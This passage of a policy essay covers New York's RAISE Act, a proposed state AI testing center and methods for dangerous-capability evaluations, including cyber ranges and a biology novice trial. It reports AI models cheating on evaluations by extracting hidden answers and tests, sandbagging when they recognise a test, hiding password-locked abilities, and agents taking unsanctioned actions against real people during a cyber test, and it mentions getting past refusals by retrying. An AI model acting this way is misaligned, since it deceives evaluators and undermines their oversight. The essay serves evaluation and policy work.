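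Suppose a company's framework promises to release a model with dangerous biological knowledge only if its safeguards withstand known jailbreaks. If NYCAIRR then defeats the safeguards with a jailbreak published months earlier, the attorney general has a case. If the framework had promised only to "consider" resistance to jailbreaks, the same finding might have no legal effect. This is a serious weakness in the act, because it gives cautious lawyers a reason to keep a company's promises vague. A company can also defend a false statement by showing that the statement was made in good faith and was reasonable under the circumstances.

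The penalty is at most $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. For a company just over the revenue threshold, $1 million is about 0.2% of a year's revenue, and for the largest developers it is trivial. A company that fails to register pays $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, plus whatever it owes toward the cost of administering the act. Smaller frontier developers must publish basic transparency reports and report incidents, but only large ones face the $1 million and $3 million penalties. The act does not let DIGIT delay a release or withdraw a model.

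NYCAIRR could also report a problem to DIGIT as a critical safety incident, as any member of the public may. DIGIT must review reports from developers but may choose whether to review those from the public. Few laboratory findings would qualify, because most of the definition requires death, injury or catastrophic harm. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if the deception demonstrates a materially greater catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. Even a break-in like the one at Hugging Face would not clearly count if nobody were hurt.

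New York requires developers to report a qualifying incident within 72 hours of having enough facts to reasonably believe it occurred, so they cannot wait for a full investigation. California allows 15 days. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must also tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026) notes that this warning does not replace the report to the state.

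Other laws may give a finding more force. Crowell & Moring's *New York Attorney General Establishes First-of-its-Kind AI Enforcement Unit* (2026) reports that on 17 November 2026 Attorney General Letitia James announced a unit to lead enforcement of the RAISE Act and other AI laws and provide technical expertise for investigations across her office. State attorneys general have generally used broader consumer protection laws against AI companies, according to Legal 500's *NYAG's New ASSET Unit Signals Increasing AI-Related Enforcement Activity From States* (2026). If a company advertises that its chatbot never discusses self-harm with children and NYCAIRR finds that it often does, the attorney general may be able to use those laws instead of the RAISE Act.

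### What CAISI gets by asking

The federal government gets access to models before release through CAISI's voluntary agreements with five leading developers. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed theirs in May 2026, joining Anthropic and OpenAI. New York has no comparable set of agreements.

CAISI's access, like any access by consent, is legally weak because a developer can decline to renew it or offer less next time. But CAISI has more to offer in return. As a federal body, it can draw on government specialists in weapons and cyberattacks, including people with access to classified information, and a company may want good relations with Washington for other reasons. A state university has to rely more on the quality of its science and on how much developers value its good opinion.

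The RAISE Act does not entitle New York to the results of CAISI's tests. A large developer must summarize the involvement of outside evaluators in its transparency report, so the public may learn that CAISI tested a model and roughly what happened. NYCAIRR could ask CAISI to share the full results, but CAISI would have to consider its promises to the developers, and the current administration is hostile to much state regulation of AI.

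### Other ways for a state to get access

NYCAIRR could negotiate its own agreements with developers. A useful agreement would specify the model version, the minimum number of days of access before release, and whether the center gets the chain of thought and a version without refusals. It should also specify who may see the findings before publication and how long a developer may delay publication. Without these terms, a promise of "early access" could mean three days with the public product and no right to publish.

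Confidentiality concerns may make developers reluctant to share records. The RAISE Act exempts specified filings to DIGIT from New York's open-records law, but it does not mention files that a developer gives directly to a university. Although the open-records law has a general exception for trade secrets, a developer might want firmer assurance before sharing details of an unreleased model.

The state could also use its purchasing power, as Maryland does, and make testing a condition of sale. This works best for the product the agency is buying. A developer might accept a test of its benefits chatbot but reject a contract that required access to every model it was still training, especially if the contract was small.

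Of these routes, only a new statute could compel an unwilling developer to let the state test an unreleased model. Legislators would have to decide which models the statute covers, how long before release testing takes place, whether safeguards are removed for testing, who protects the model from theft, and what happens after a bad result. Illinois has already gone further than New York by requiring independent safety audits. In New York, DIGIT can recommend changes to the RAISE Act in its annual report, but the first report is not due until 2028.

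Legal protection for researchers would be a smaller change. Terms of service often forbid attempts to get around safeguards, which is what a jailbreak test does. The RAISE Act exempts university researchers from its duties, but not from the terms they accepted when they opened an account.

A state could bar companies from suing researchers who test in good faith, as long as they protect any personal data they come across and report dangerous flaws privately before making them public. It could also forbid companies to close a researcher's account in retaliation. But New York cannot waive federal computer crime law, and a protected researcher would still see only the public product. Even so, such a law would help university groups across the state, and it would not require a developer to reveal an unreleased model.

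Employees may be another source of internal records. In September 2026, the attorney general's office drew technology workers' attention to a portal for reporting dangerous and possibly illegal AI development, according to Spangler. A whistleblower could reveal a failed test that no filing mentioned. But the evidence would go to the attorney general, and a center can hardly plan its testing around leaks.

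### The federal challenge to state AI laws

President Donald Trump's December 2025 executive order calls for a "minimally burdensome" national policy on AI and provides for a task force to challenge state laws that conflict with it. When Spangler asked about New York's plans in September 2026, a White House official said that a patchwork of conflicting state laws would undermine American innovation. Hochul called Trump's approach an "abdication of responsibility of epic proportions".

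An executive order cannot by itself cancel a state law. The task force would have to persuade a court that the law violated the Constitution or conflicted with valid federal law. Congress could also preempt state rules by passing a statute that overrides them.

At the start of December 2026, the RAISE Act was still due to take effect on 1 January. The state had opened its registration portal, and law firms were advising developers to prepare. Crowell & Moring wrote on 27 November that the laws in New York, California and Illinois had together created a de facto national standard for the most advanced developers. It also noted that the incoming majorities in Congress had promised federal action on AI. Such action may threaten the act more than the task force does, although Congress could just as well set a federal minimum and leave stricter state rules in place. The act already allows DIGIT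 to let developers meet their incident-reporting duty by following an equivalent or stricter federal requirement, provided they send the state a copy.

A center that only tests public products and publishes what it finds would be hard to challenge on these grounds, because it imposes no duty on developers that a court could strike down. A company could still dispute the results or sue over a false statement, but that would be a different kind of case. Voluntary agreements are similarly safe, because the developer has consented. Purchasing conditions are also fairly safe, at least when they concern the product on offer. The executive order says that the federal legislation it proposes should not override state laws on government procurement and use of AI.

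The federal government could still use funding to pressure the center. The order tells federal agencies to consider whether they can make some discretionary grants conditional on a state's AI laws, and NYCAIRR's scientists work at universities that depend heavily on federal research grants. If a court or Congress blocked the RAISE Act, the center would also lose whatever records reached it through DIGIT, though it could keep testing released models. A law requiring developers to submit unreleased models for testing would close the gap that Engadget identified, but it would be an obvious target for the task force.

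## How a test is designed, run and scored

Once a center has access to a model, it has to turn a concern about harm into a test that others could repeat. Suppose it wants to know whether a new model would help a criminal with little training carry out a ransomware attack on a county hospital, locking the hospital's files until it pays. The testers have to identify the abilities the attack requires, choose tasks that test them, measure how well people do on those tasks, run the model on them, score it, and decide what they can conclude from the score.

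### From the harm to the tasks

"Could this model help someone attack a hospital?" is too broad a question to test. The attacker has to get into the network, take over an administrator's account, reach the patient records and disable the backups. The testers first need to decide which of these steps the attacker could not manage without the model. If stolen passwords are cheap to buy, a model that can get past the login page adds little, and the testers should instead test whether it can get from an ordinary account to the backups.

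*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), published by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, asks evaluators to define what they are measuring before they build or run anything, to state what they are leaving out, and to measure separate skills separately. CAISI and UK AISI both belong to the network. The guidance is for automatically scored tests, but much of it also applies to agents, which are AI systems that use tools and work through many steps on their own. CAISI's draft guidance, which NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* opened for comment until 31 March 2026, also starts with objectives. Both sets of guidance are voluntary.

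A center that skips this step will probably measure whatever is easiest to score. It could run a multiple-choice quiz on network security in an afternoon, but a high score would show that the model can answer questions about attacks, not that it can carry one out.

Skill at one kind of task may not carry over to another. METR measures a model's ability by its "time horizon". A model with a one-hour time horizon succeeds half the time at tasks that take human experts an hour. METR (2026) found that time horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve looking at a screen and operating a computer than for software and research tasks. A model that scores well on programming might therefore fail at an attack that requires clicking through a hospital's records program.

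The tasks also have to be suitably difficult. If every model completes all of them, or none, the results can't be used to compare the models. Private tasks are better than public ones, because a model's training data may include public tasks and their answers.

### How well people do

A human baseline, people's results on the same tasks, depends on whom the center tests. The center would compare novices with and without the model to learn whether it helps a criminal with little training. It would need professional security testers to learn whether the model could replace a skilled accomplice. If the center tested only professionals, it might call a model weak for trailing them even though the model far outperformed the people most likely to misuse it.

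*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) describes how METR timed people with relevant expertise on software and research tasks so that it could state a model's ability in human working time. Testers still have to choose how to average the times and how to count unfinished attempts. If two experts finish a task in two hours and eight hours, the ordinary average is five hours but the geometric mean is four. A third expert who gives up after ten hours is left out of both averages unless the testers decide how to count the attempt.

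The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a series of puzzle benchmarks for AI, used the general public instead. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the foundation tested about 500 people on ARC-AGI-3, a set of turn-based games whose rules and goals players must work out for themselves. The baseline for each level is the median number of actions among only the players who completed it. ARC Prize says that humans can solve 100% of the games. But a model's score also depends on how few actions it needs, and OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human tester would score 48% on that measure. A model that scored 60% would therefore look worse than people if compared with the 100% figure, but better if compared with the 48% estimate.

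### Choosing the harness

The same benchmark shows how much a harness can change the result. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, ARC Prize reported two scores for it on the same day, 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another.

ARC Prize's Standard harness gives every company's models the same plain interface. Between turns, a model keeps only any notes it has written. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between turns and condenses long histories, using features that OpenAI designed for its models. ARC Prize ran both harnesses at several levels of reasoning effort, a setting for how much the model reasons before acting.

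| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra did better in the second harness with the reasoning setting at "none" than in the first at maximum effort. The 99.9% run also cost less than the 62.7% run, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000.

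OpenAI had already found the likely reason with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each turn. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest moves. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and condensed the history instead, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI has an interest in high scores, but ARC Prize's runs with Astra support OpenAI's explanation.

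The right harness depends on the question. ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare models under equal conditions, and the Provider Adapter to measure how well a model does with the features its developer built for it. The Provider Adapter matters more for the hospital test, since a criminal would use a product with its memory intact. If the center used only the Standard harness, it might report a limitation in the model that no attacker would face.

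A more elaborate harness doesn't always help. METR (2026) compared its own general-purpose harnesses with Claude Code and Codex, which Anthropic and OpenAI had optimized for their own models. It found no significant difference for Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5. In case Claude Code had run short of tokens, the pieces of text that a model reads and writes, METR raised the limit from 8 million to 32 million, but the estimate barely changed. But Gundlach, Brown and colleagues found tentative evidence that harnesses built for a particular benchmark can beat a general-purpose one. A center can't know in advance whether a specialized harness will help, so it should try at least two harnesses on some of its tasks and publish the results from each.

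### Getting the model's best performance

Choosing a good harness is part of elicitation. The UK AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* lists other methods, such as prompts that break a problem into steps, access to a command line, choosing the best of several answers, and having copies of the model criticize each other's work. It cites research in which such methods improved performance as much as training the model with 5 to 20 times more computation would have. If a center gives the model each task only once, with a bare prompt, it may be testing a much weaker system than an attacker could assemble.

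Testers should decide how much effort to make based on which attackers they are worried about. The institute suggests matching the methods to the skills and resources of different malicious actors. To represent a criminal with little training, the hospital test might use the public product and ready-made tools. A second version, with a custom harness and a larger budget, could represent an organized gang. If the model failed the first and passed the second, the hospital would know which attackers to prepare for.

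Testers can also make a model look better than it is. If they rewrite the prompt 30 times and keep whichever version scores best on their 50 tasks, some of the improvement will come from luck and some from the prompt happening to suit those tasks. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science considers this one of the most common and serious mistakes in elicitation. As a starting point, it recommends using two to five tasks for exploration, 70% to 80% of the tasks for tuning, and the remaining 20% to 30% for the published score.

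That advice is hard for a small center to follow. With 50 tasks, it would leave only 10 to 15 for the published score, too few for a precise result. The network calls its percentages a rule of thumb. A center could instead tune its prompts on public tasks and save all its private ones for the final run. Either way, it should record every setting it tried and dropped, so that others can judge whether the final test was fair. The record should also show whether the model's safeguards were on.

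### Deciding what counts as success

Scoring errors sometimes have trivial causes. When METR compared harnesses, its scoring program rejected some correct answers because they contained extra spaces or line breaks. METR discovered this by reading the records of tasks on which one harness did surprisingly badly. If it had looked only at the averages, it would have mistaken the scoring error for a weakness in the harness.

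An automatic score can also miss what people care about. METR (2025) took 18 issues from two open-source software projects and scored an AI agent's work on them twice, once with the original programmers' automatic tests and once by manual review. METR wanted to explain why AI tools had slowed experienced programmers down in a trial that included many hour-long tasks, even though Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a time horizon of about an hour. It hypothesized that automatic tests don't check some of what makes work usable.

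Another difficulty is cheating, which NIST defines as exploiting a gap between what a task is meant to measure and how the testers implemented it. For example, if the testers in the hospital exercise left the administrator's password in a text file, a model could "complete" the attack by reading the file.

In June, METR (2026) found more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same harness. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. In others, it slipped code that revealed the hidden tests into its intermediate submissions.

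METR's estimate of the model's time horizon depended almost entirely on how it counted these attempts:

| How METR counts a cheating attempt | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As a failure, its usual rule | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As a success | More than 270 hours | Outside the range the tasks can measure reliably |

The estimates differ so much because of how METR calculates them. According to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, METR runs a model around eight times on each task. It then fits a curve that predicts the chance of success from the logarithm of the time people need for the task, and finds the point where the chance is 50%. For a strong model, that point depends on a handful of very long tasks. When METR excluded the cheating attempts, it had no data left for several of these tasks, and the upper end of the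 interval rose to 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work.

METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. They show somewhat different things. Counting cheating as failure shows how often the model solved the problems as intended, but understates the model's ability if it could have solved them without cheating. Counting cheating as success would credit the model with work it did not do. The choice is harder in a hacking test, because breaking into the scoring system takes some of the skill the test is meant to measure. A center should report such a break-in separately, however it scores the attempt.

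Testers should choose a scoring rule before anyone has seen the results. If they choose afterward, they can pick the rule that gives the alarming or reassuring number they expected, perhaps without realizing it. In *PREP-Eval*, Carro, Burnell and colleagues propose a protocol for registering an evaluation's plan in advance. Medical researchers have long done this, and a state center could do the same at little cost. The center would still have to read the records of its runs for kinds of cheating it had not foreseen in its plan.

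### How little ten runs can show

Suppose the model completes the hospital attack in 3 of 10 runs and its successor completes it in 6 of 10, so the success rate appears to have doubled. UK AISI has obtained these same counts in a simulated network attack.

The 95% Wilson interval, a good choice for small samples, contains the true success rates that are reasonably compatible with the observed count. For a success rate p in n runs, its ends are

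(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96.

If a model succeeds in 3 of 10 runs, the 95% confidence interval for its true success rate is about 11% to 60%. For 6 of 10, the interval is about 31% to 83%. Two models that each have a true rate of 45% would differ by three or more successes in ten runs about a quarter of the time. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real rise from 30% to 60%, a center would need about 42 runs of each model.

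Many testers use a simpler formula, p ± 1.96√(p(1 − p)/n), which fails badly when a model never succeeds. With 0 successes in 10 runs, the interval runs from 0% to 0%, as if the center were certain that the model could never do the task. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) tested such formulas on simulated data with known true values. Even with 100 questions, the simple formula's 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. The paper recommends the Wilson interval or a Bayesian one.

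If a model never succeeds in n independent runs, the upper 95% confidence bound on its success rate is roughly 3/n. This comes from setting (1 − p)ⁿ, the chance of seeing no success when the true rate is p, equal to 5% and solving for p. After 100 runs without a success, the true rate could still be about 3%, and the center would need 300 such runs to lower the bound to 1%. The same arithmetic applies to a safeguard that has not yet failed.

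Small differences between low rates take even more runs to detect. Suppose one model's safeguards fail 5% of the time and another's fail 10%. The center would need about 435 runs of each model to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. With 50 runs of each, it would usually find no significant difference, even though one model's safeguards fail twice as often.

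### Why repeated runs count for less

These calculations assume the runs are independent, but repeated runs of the same task usually aren't. A model that has disabled a particular backup system once will probably do so again, so the tenth attempt adds less information than the first.

Suppose the center runs each of 20 tasks 10 times and finds a correlation of 0.5 between runs of the same task. It calculates the equivalent number of independent runs by dividing the total by 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the number of runs per task and r is the correlation. Here, 200 divided by 5.5 is about 36. If the overall success rate was 30%, the 95% confidence interval is about 18% to 46%. Treating all 200 runs as independent would give an interval of 24% to 37%, which is too narrow.

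Running the same tasks more often barely helps. With 20 runs of each task, the 400 runs would be worth about 38 independent runs, and no amount of repetition would raise that above 40. Spreading the original 200 runs over 40 tasks, with five runs each, would make them worth about 67. Most of a limited budget should therefore go into more tasks, even though writing a good task takes much longer than rerunning an old one. This reduction applies when the center wants to generalize to similar tasks it has not tried. If it cares only about these 20, for example because they copy the actual systems of one hospital, every run counts in full.

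Real tests have the same problem. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, examined a reading test with many questions about each passage. The standard error, a measure of the uncertainty in the average, was about three times as large once he accounted for the grouping of questions by passage. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that the standard errors in typical evaluations are 40% to 60% too small. If the standard error behind a published margin of plus or minus 5 points is half what it should be, the real margin is plus or minus 10 points.

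Miller also describes a way to compare two models more precisely using the same tasks. Both models attempt every task, and the testers compare their scores task by task instead of comparing their averages. This removes the variation that comes from some tasks being hard for both models. In his example, where the two models' scores have a correlation of 0.5, this reduces the variance of the difference by a third, which is as good as having 50% more tasks. The method needs no extra resources, so a center has little reason not to use it.

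NIST applied a family of more elaborate statistical models to the results of 22 frontier models on three common benchmarks, and found that these methods often measured the uncertainty more precisely than current techniques. If a new center published the score for every run, outsiders could use the method they prefer.

### Saying what the result means

Even a careful test can be reported carelessly. After Astra's launch, many reports compared its 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 with 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the first score came from the Provider Adapter and the second from the Standard harness, so part of the apparent leap was due to the change of harness. The Next Web admits that its own launch coverage made the same comparison.

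METR's report on an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, is a better example. METR named the two dangers it had considered, that the model might automate AI research or that it might copy itself and operate beyond human control. It judged the model a low-risk incremental improvement on both, and gave a time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes, with a range of 1 hour 15 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. Readers can see how uncertain the measurement was, and nobody could fairly quote the report as saying that the model was safe in general.

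Negative results need the most careful wording, because a model can fail a test and still have the ability. The center may have run the test too few times. If a model succeeds at the hospital attack 5% of the time, a center that runs it ten times has a 60% chance of seeing no successes. A criminal who runs it 50 times has a 92% chance of at least one success.

The testers may also have failed to draw the ability out. The model might have refused, run out of tokens, lacked a tool that an attacker would have, or recognized the test and deliberately performed below its ability. *The Elicitation Game* notes that people have sometimes drawn hidden abilities out of models long after their release. For the paper, researchers trained models with abilities that appear only when the user supplies a password, then tried to bring them out by other means. A tester who didn't know about the password would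 see the model fail and have no reason to suspect that it had the ability.

A center can at least show that its test can detect success. It could have a security professional attempt the attack through the same harness, with the same tools and time limit, or run a model that has completed similar attacks before. If neither succeeds, the test may be broken, and the new model's failure is weak evidence that it can't carry out the attack.

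Suppose the hospital test passes that check, and the new model then fails at 60 different tasks, with one run of each. "The model cannot attack hospitals" would be wrong. The center could defend something closer to this:

> We gave this version of the model, with its refusals removed, 60 tasks based on attacks on hospital networks. It completed none of them within 8 million tokens per task. If these tasks are representative, its success rate on similar tasks in this setup is probably below 5%. An attacker with better tools, a larger budget or skilled human help might do better. We did not test later versions of the model.

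This is less quotable, but a hospital's security chief can use it, and another laboratory can try to prove it wrong.

Sometimes an evaluator should report that a test did not work. METR did so for GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, but still concluded that the model's abilities were not significantly beyond those of the best existing models. It disclosed that it based this judgment on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared with it. The conclusion may well be right, but it depends partly on the developer's own figures. A state center in the same position would have to tell legislators which parts of its conclusion came from its own measurements and which came from the company.

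## Testing for dangerous capabilities

Some dangerous capabilities are easier for a university to test than others. It can build a simulated computer network and let a model attack it. It can also test whether a model helps novices with biology laboratory work on harmless stand-ins for dangerous organisms. Automated AI research is harder to test, because the most important examples happen inside companies, on models and computers that outsiders can't use.

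### A 32-step attack on a simulated company

Testers measure a model's hacking ability in two main ways. In a capture-the-flag challenge, the model exploits a weakness in one system to retrieve a hidden piece of text. In a cyber range, it has to link many such steps to take over a simulated network. The Last Ones, a UK AISI range, has about 20 computers and a built-in attack route of 32 steps, from reconnaissance to control of the whole network. The institute estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it.

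Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish. According to UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (April 2026), it succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Each attempt could use up to 100 million tokens, and Mythos Preview's performance was still improving at that limit.

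In May, UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had finished the range in 6 of 10 attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. Ten attempts are too few to establish that the newer version was better, but it also finished Cooling Tower, a range focused on industrial equipment that no model had completed before. The April version had got stuck among that range's ordinary office computers, so its failure did not measure its ability to attack industrial equipment.

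An average number of steps can also obscure the fact that a model sometimes completes every step. In July, UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI was about to release as an open-weight model. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports an average of 17 steps, against 28.5 for the leading American models. One of Kimi K3's ten attempts completed every step, even though its average was only about halfway, and an attacker may need only one success.

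These tests quickly become too easy for new models. UK AISI also has a set of narrower hacking tasks, on which it limits models to 2.5 million tokens. By May, Mythos Preview was completing the six longest tasks every time, even with that limit.

### Zero Energy

UK AISI spent five months building a much harder range, Zero Energy, with help from the American security company SpecterOps and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes the range as the network of a fictional research company, divided into three separately administered parts. It has protections such as a dedicated computer for administrators and software that watches each machine for attacks. The builders did not deliberately include a route through it. They told the models to take control of the research computers and gave no further guidance.

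UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) reports that both OpenAI models succeeded in every completed run. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* gives the counts as 12 of 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 of 11 for GPT-6 Astra, which lost one run to an infrastructure fault. GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded, although it had the best result on The Last Ones in July, as The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* reported. So success on a weakly defended range does not reliably predict how a model will do on a better defended one.

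The median run took GPT-6.2 Astra 15.4 hours and cost $168. The models tested hypotheses about the systems they encountered and built or repaired their own tools, behavior UK AISI had not seen on its earlier ranges. The institute had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve Zero Energy, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. Forecasts by professional test builders can evidently be wrong by a wide margin, and a state center should expect its own tests to become obsolete early too.

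### What simulated success implies about real networks

Zero Energy was easier to attack than a well-defended company in several respects. UK AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, and nobody was watching the network or responding to alarms. One of Windows' built-in protections was off because it worked badly in the simulation. A router error also let the models reach internal services directly, so the test does not show whether they could have broken in from outside. In the next version, UK AISI plans to test models that start outside the network and models that start with internal access.

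The test may have understated the danger in other ways. UK AISI thinks that better tools, larger budgets or a human guide could improve the results, which it calls "a floor, not a ceiling", as quoted in The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). Many real networks are also weaker than the one in the test, as Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, points out in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. He thinks it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some share of British company networks on their own, but he sees no evidence that they could evade a capable security team.

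The distinction matters for a state. If nobody watches a county hospital's network at night, a median run that began at 6 p.m. on Friday would end before 9:30 on Saturday morning. The lack of defenders in the simulation should give the hospital little comfort, because it has none either. The result leaves the risk to a bank with staff watching around the clock largely unknown, because no model faced a human response in Zero Energy.

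Tests on real products and systems can fill part of the gap. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes attacks on current off-the-shelf software and hardware with no planted flaws. GPT-6 Astra succeeded at 63% of the easy challenges, compared with 14% for GPT-5.6 Sol. UK AISI also spent two weeks using several models to search a separate test copy of its own research platform. It found several real faults, including one that let an attacker impersonate other users. The exercise shows that models can find weaknesses in a defended system with its owner's help, but not that a hostile outsider could do the same undetected.

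### Hacking tests within a university's reach

Without outside help, a university could run public hacking tests on open-weight models, and could even write the tests. UK AISI and CAISI's assessment of Kimi K3 relied heavily on ExploitBench, a set of 41 tasks that Carnegie Mellon University built from recent flaws in the software that runs web code in the Chrome browser. Kimi K3 scored 32% but never gained full control of a target. The most capable models gained full control on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks.

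Running a model costs much less than building a good cyber range. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that an attempt at The Last Ones cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, an estimated $46 with the open-weight GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Ten attempts with each would cost about $1,320. A new center would find it much harder to afford the five months of specialist work that went into Zero Energy.

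Open-weight models are probably the best place for a state center to start, because their safeguards rarely interfere with testing. When DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a request, UK AISI got past the refusal by trying again. UK AISI estimates that the best open-weight models are 4 to 7 months behind the best closed models at hacking, so a state could also use these tests to learn when criminals could get the abilities of the best closed model from several months earlier, without its safeguards. The NCSC expects open-weight models comparable to Astra during 2027.

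CAISI already does some of this work quickly. It published its 21-page *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) 22 days after the model's release. A state center would add little by repeating those tests, but it could add more by asking a public hospital or state agency for a staging copy of one of its systems and testing whether the same models can break into it. CAISI has less reason to study a county's benefits system, and a state university may get the county's consent more easily.

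The center would need developers' cooperation to test closed models with their safeguards off, and help from security companies or UK AISI with difficult cyber ranges. It would also need strong containment, since agents in one UK AISI cyber test took unsanctioned action against real people and organizations. It could not test a company's live network without its consent, or judge how a model would perform against classified defenses.

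### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

The leading test for biology was a laboratory experiment. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI models help novices with the kind of work needed to build a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, to two groups. In one, 76 people could use the internet but no AI tools. In the other, 77 people could use both the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI.

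The participants attempted five tasks over eight weeks, in 39 four-hour sessions: measuring small volumes of liquid accurately, keeping human cells alive, assembling DNA, producing a type of virus that researchers use in gene therapy, and measuring RNA. They got safety training and a goal for each task, but no protocol, and had to choose their own materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The staff who judged the samples did not know which group had produced them.

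The primary result was the share of people who completed the three core tasks: cell culture, DNA assembly and virus production. Four of the 77 people with AI models (5.2%) completed them, compared with five of the 76 without AI models (6.6%). The difference was not statistically significant.

So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%. At the rates they found, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. A repeat would need about 320 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the success rate from 6.6% to 13.2%.

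The researchers then combined the evidence from all five tasks in a Bayesian model and estimated that AI assistance makes success on a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely (95% credible interval 0.74 to 2.62). If 10% of novices would succeed with the internet alone, the estimate implies that about 14% would succeed with AI assistance (interval about 7% to 26%). The researchers chose this analysis after the trial, which makes it weaker evidence than one planned in advance.

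Other results also suggest a modest benefit. In the cell culture task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, a difference that fell just short of statistical significance. The AI group also had higher completion rates at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. Repeating the study with those steps as the primary outcome might be more informative, since most people would complete at least some of them.

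The trial is fairly good evidence that mid-2025 models did not make novices several times more successful. It is much weaker evidence about skilled users, or about a criminal who has a year instead of eight weeks. It also did not test obtaining the materials or setting up a laboratory, which a real attacker would have to do.

The trial began with models including Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and OpenAI's o3, and added the last, Claude Opus 4.1, four days before it ended. Even that model was almost 16 months old by December 2026, so the result isn't sound evidence about the models that solved Zero Energy.

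### Why written questions give a different answer

Most biology tests are much cheaper. Evaluators ask a model questions about laboratory protocols or why an experiment failed, and compare its answers with those of experts. A center can run such a test on the day a model comes out. Hong and colleagues note that frontier models outperform experts on some of these tests.

Yet the novices who used such models finished the core tasks no more often than the other group. One likely reason is that experts write the test questions. They describe the problem in technical terms and can recognize a wrong answer, but a novice may not know what to ask. The models often gave trial participants incorrect DNA sequences and materials. Written questions also cannot test whether someone has the manual skill to keep cells free of contamination. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

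A model with a high written score therefore might not help a novice make a weapon, but it has knowledge that a more capable user may be able to draw out. A center could give every new model the written test and save laboratory trials for large advances, although it would need harder questions now that models outscore the experts.

Some useful biology tests need only computers, not a laboratory. In October 2026, UK AISI reported on a safeguard for open-weight models that work with proteins, in which the developer removes hazardous data before training. The safeguard was effective, but it did not necessarily last if someone trained the model further. A university with enough computing power could run similar studies.

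For chemistry, a center could likewise combine written questions with practical work on harmless compounds that take similar skills to make. It would have to draw cautious conclusions, because success with a harmless compound may not carry over to one that is unstable or poisons the person making it.

### Which work needs permission or federal partners

The novice trial took place in a biosafety level 2 laboratory, which many universities have for work with moderate hazards. The trial involved human participants, so an ethics board reviewed and approved it. A university that receives money from the National Institutes of Health must also have a biosafety committee review most work with engineered DNA. These approvals take time, but they are routine for a medical school.

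| Work | What it requires | Could a university center do it? |
|---|---|---|
| Written questions on published biology or chemistry | Secure storage for dangerous questions and answers | Yes, alone |
| A novice trial with harmless stand-ins | Ethics and biosafety approval, a suitable laboratory, and models that don't block the questions | Yes, with developers' help |
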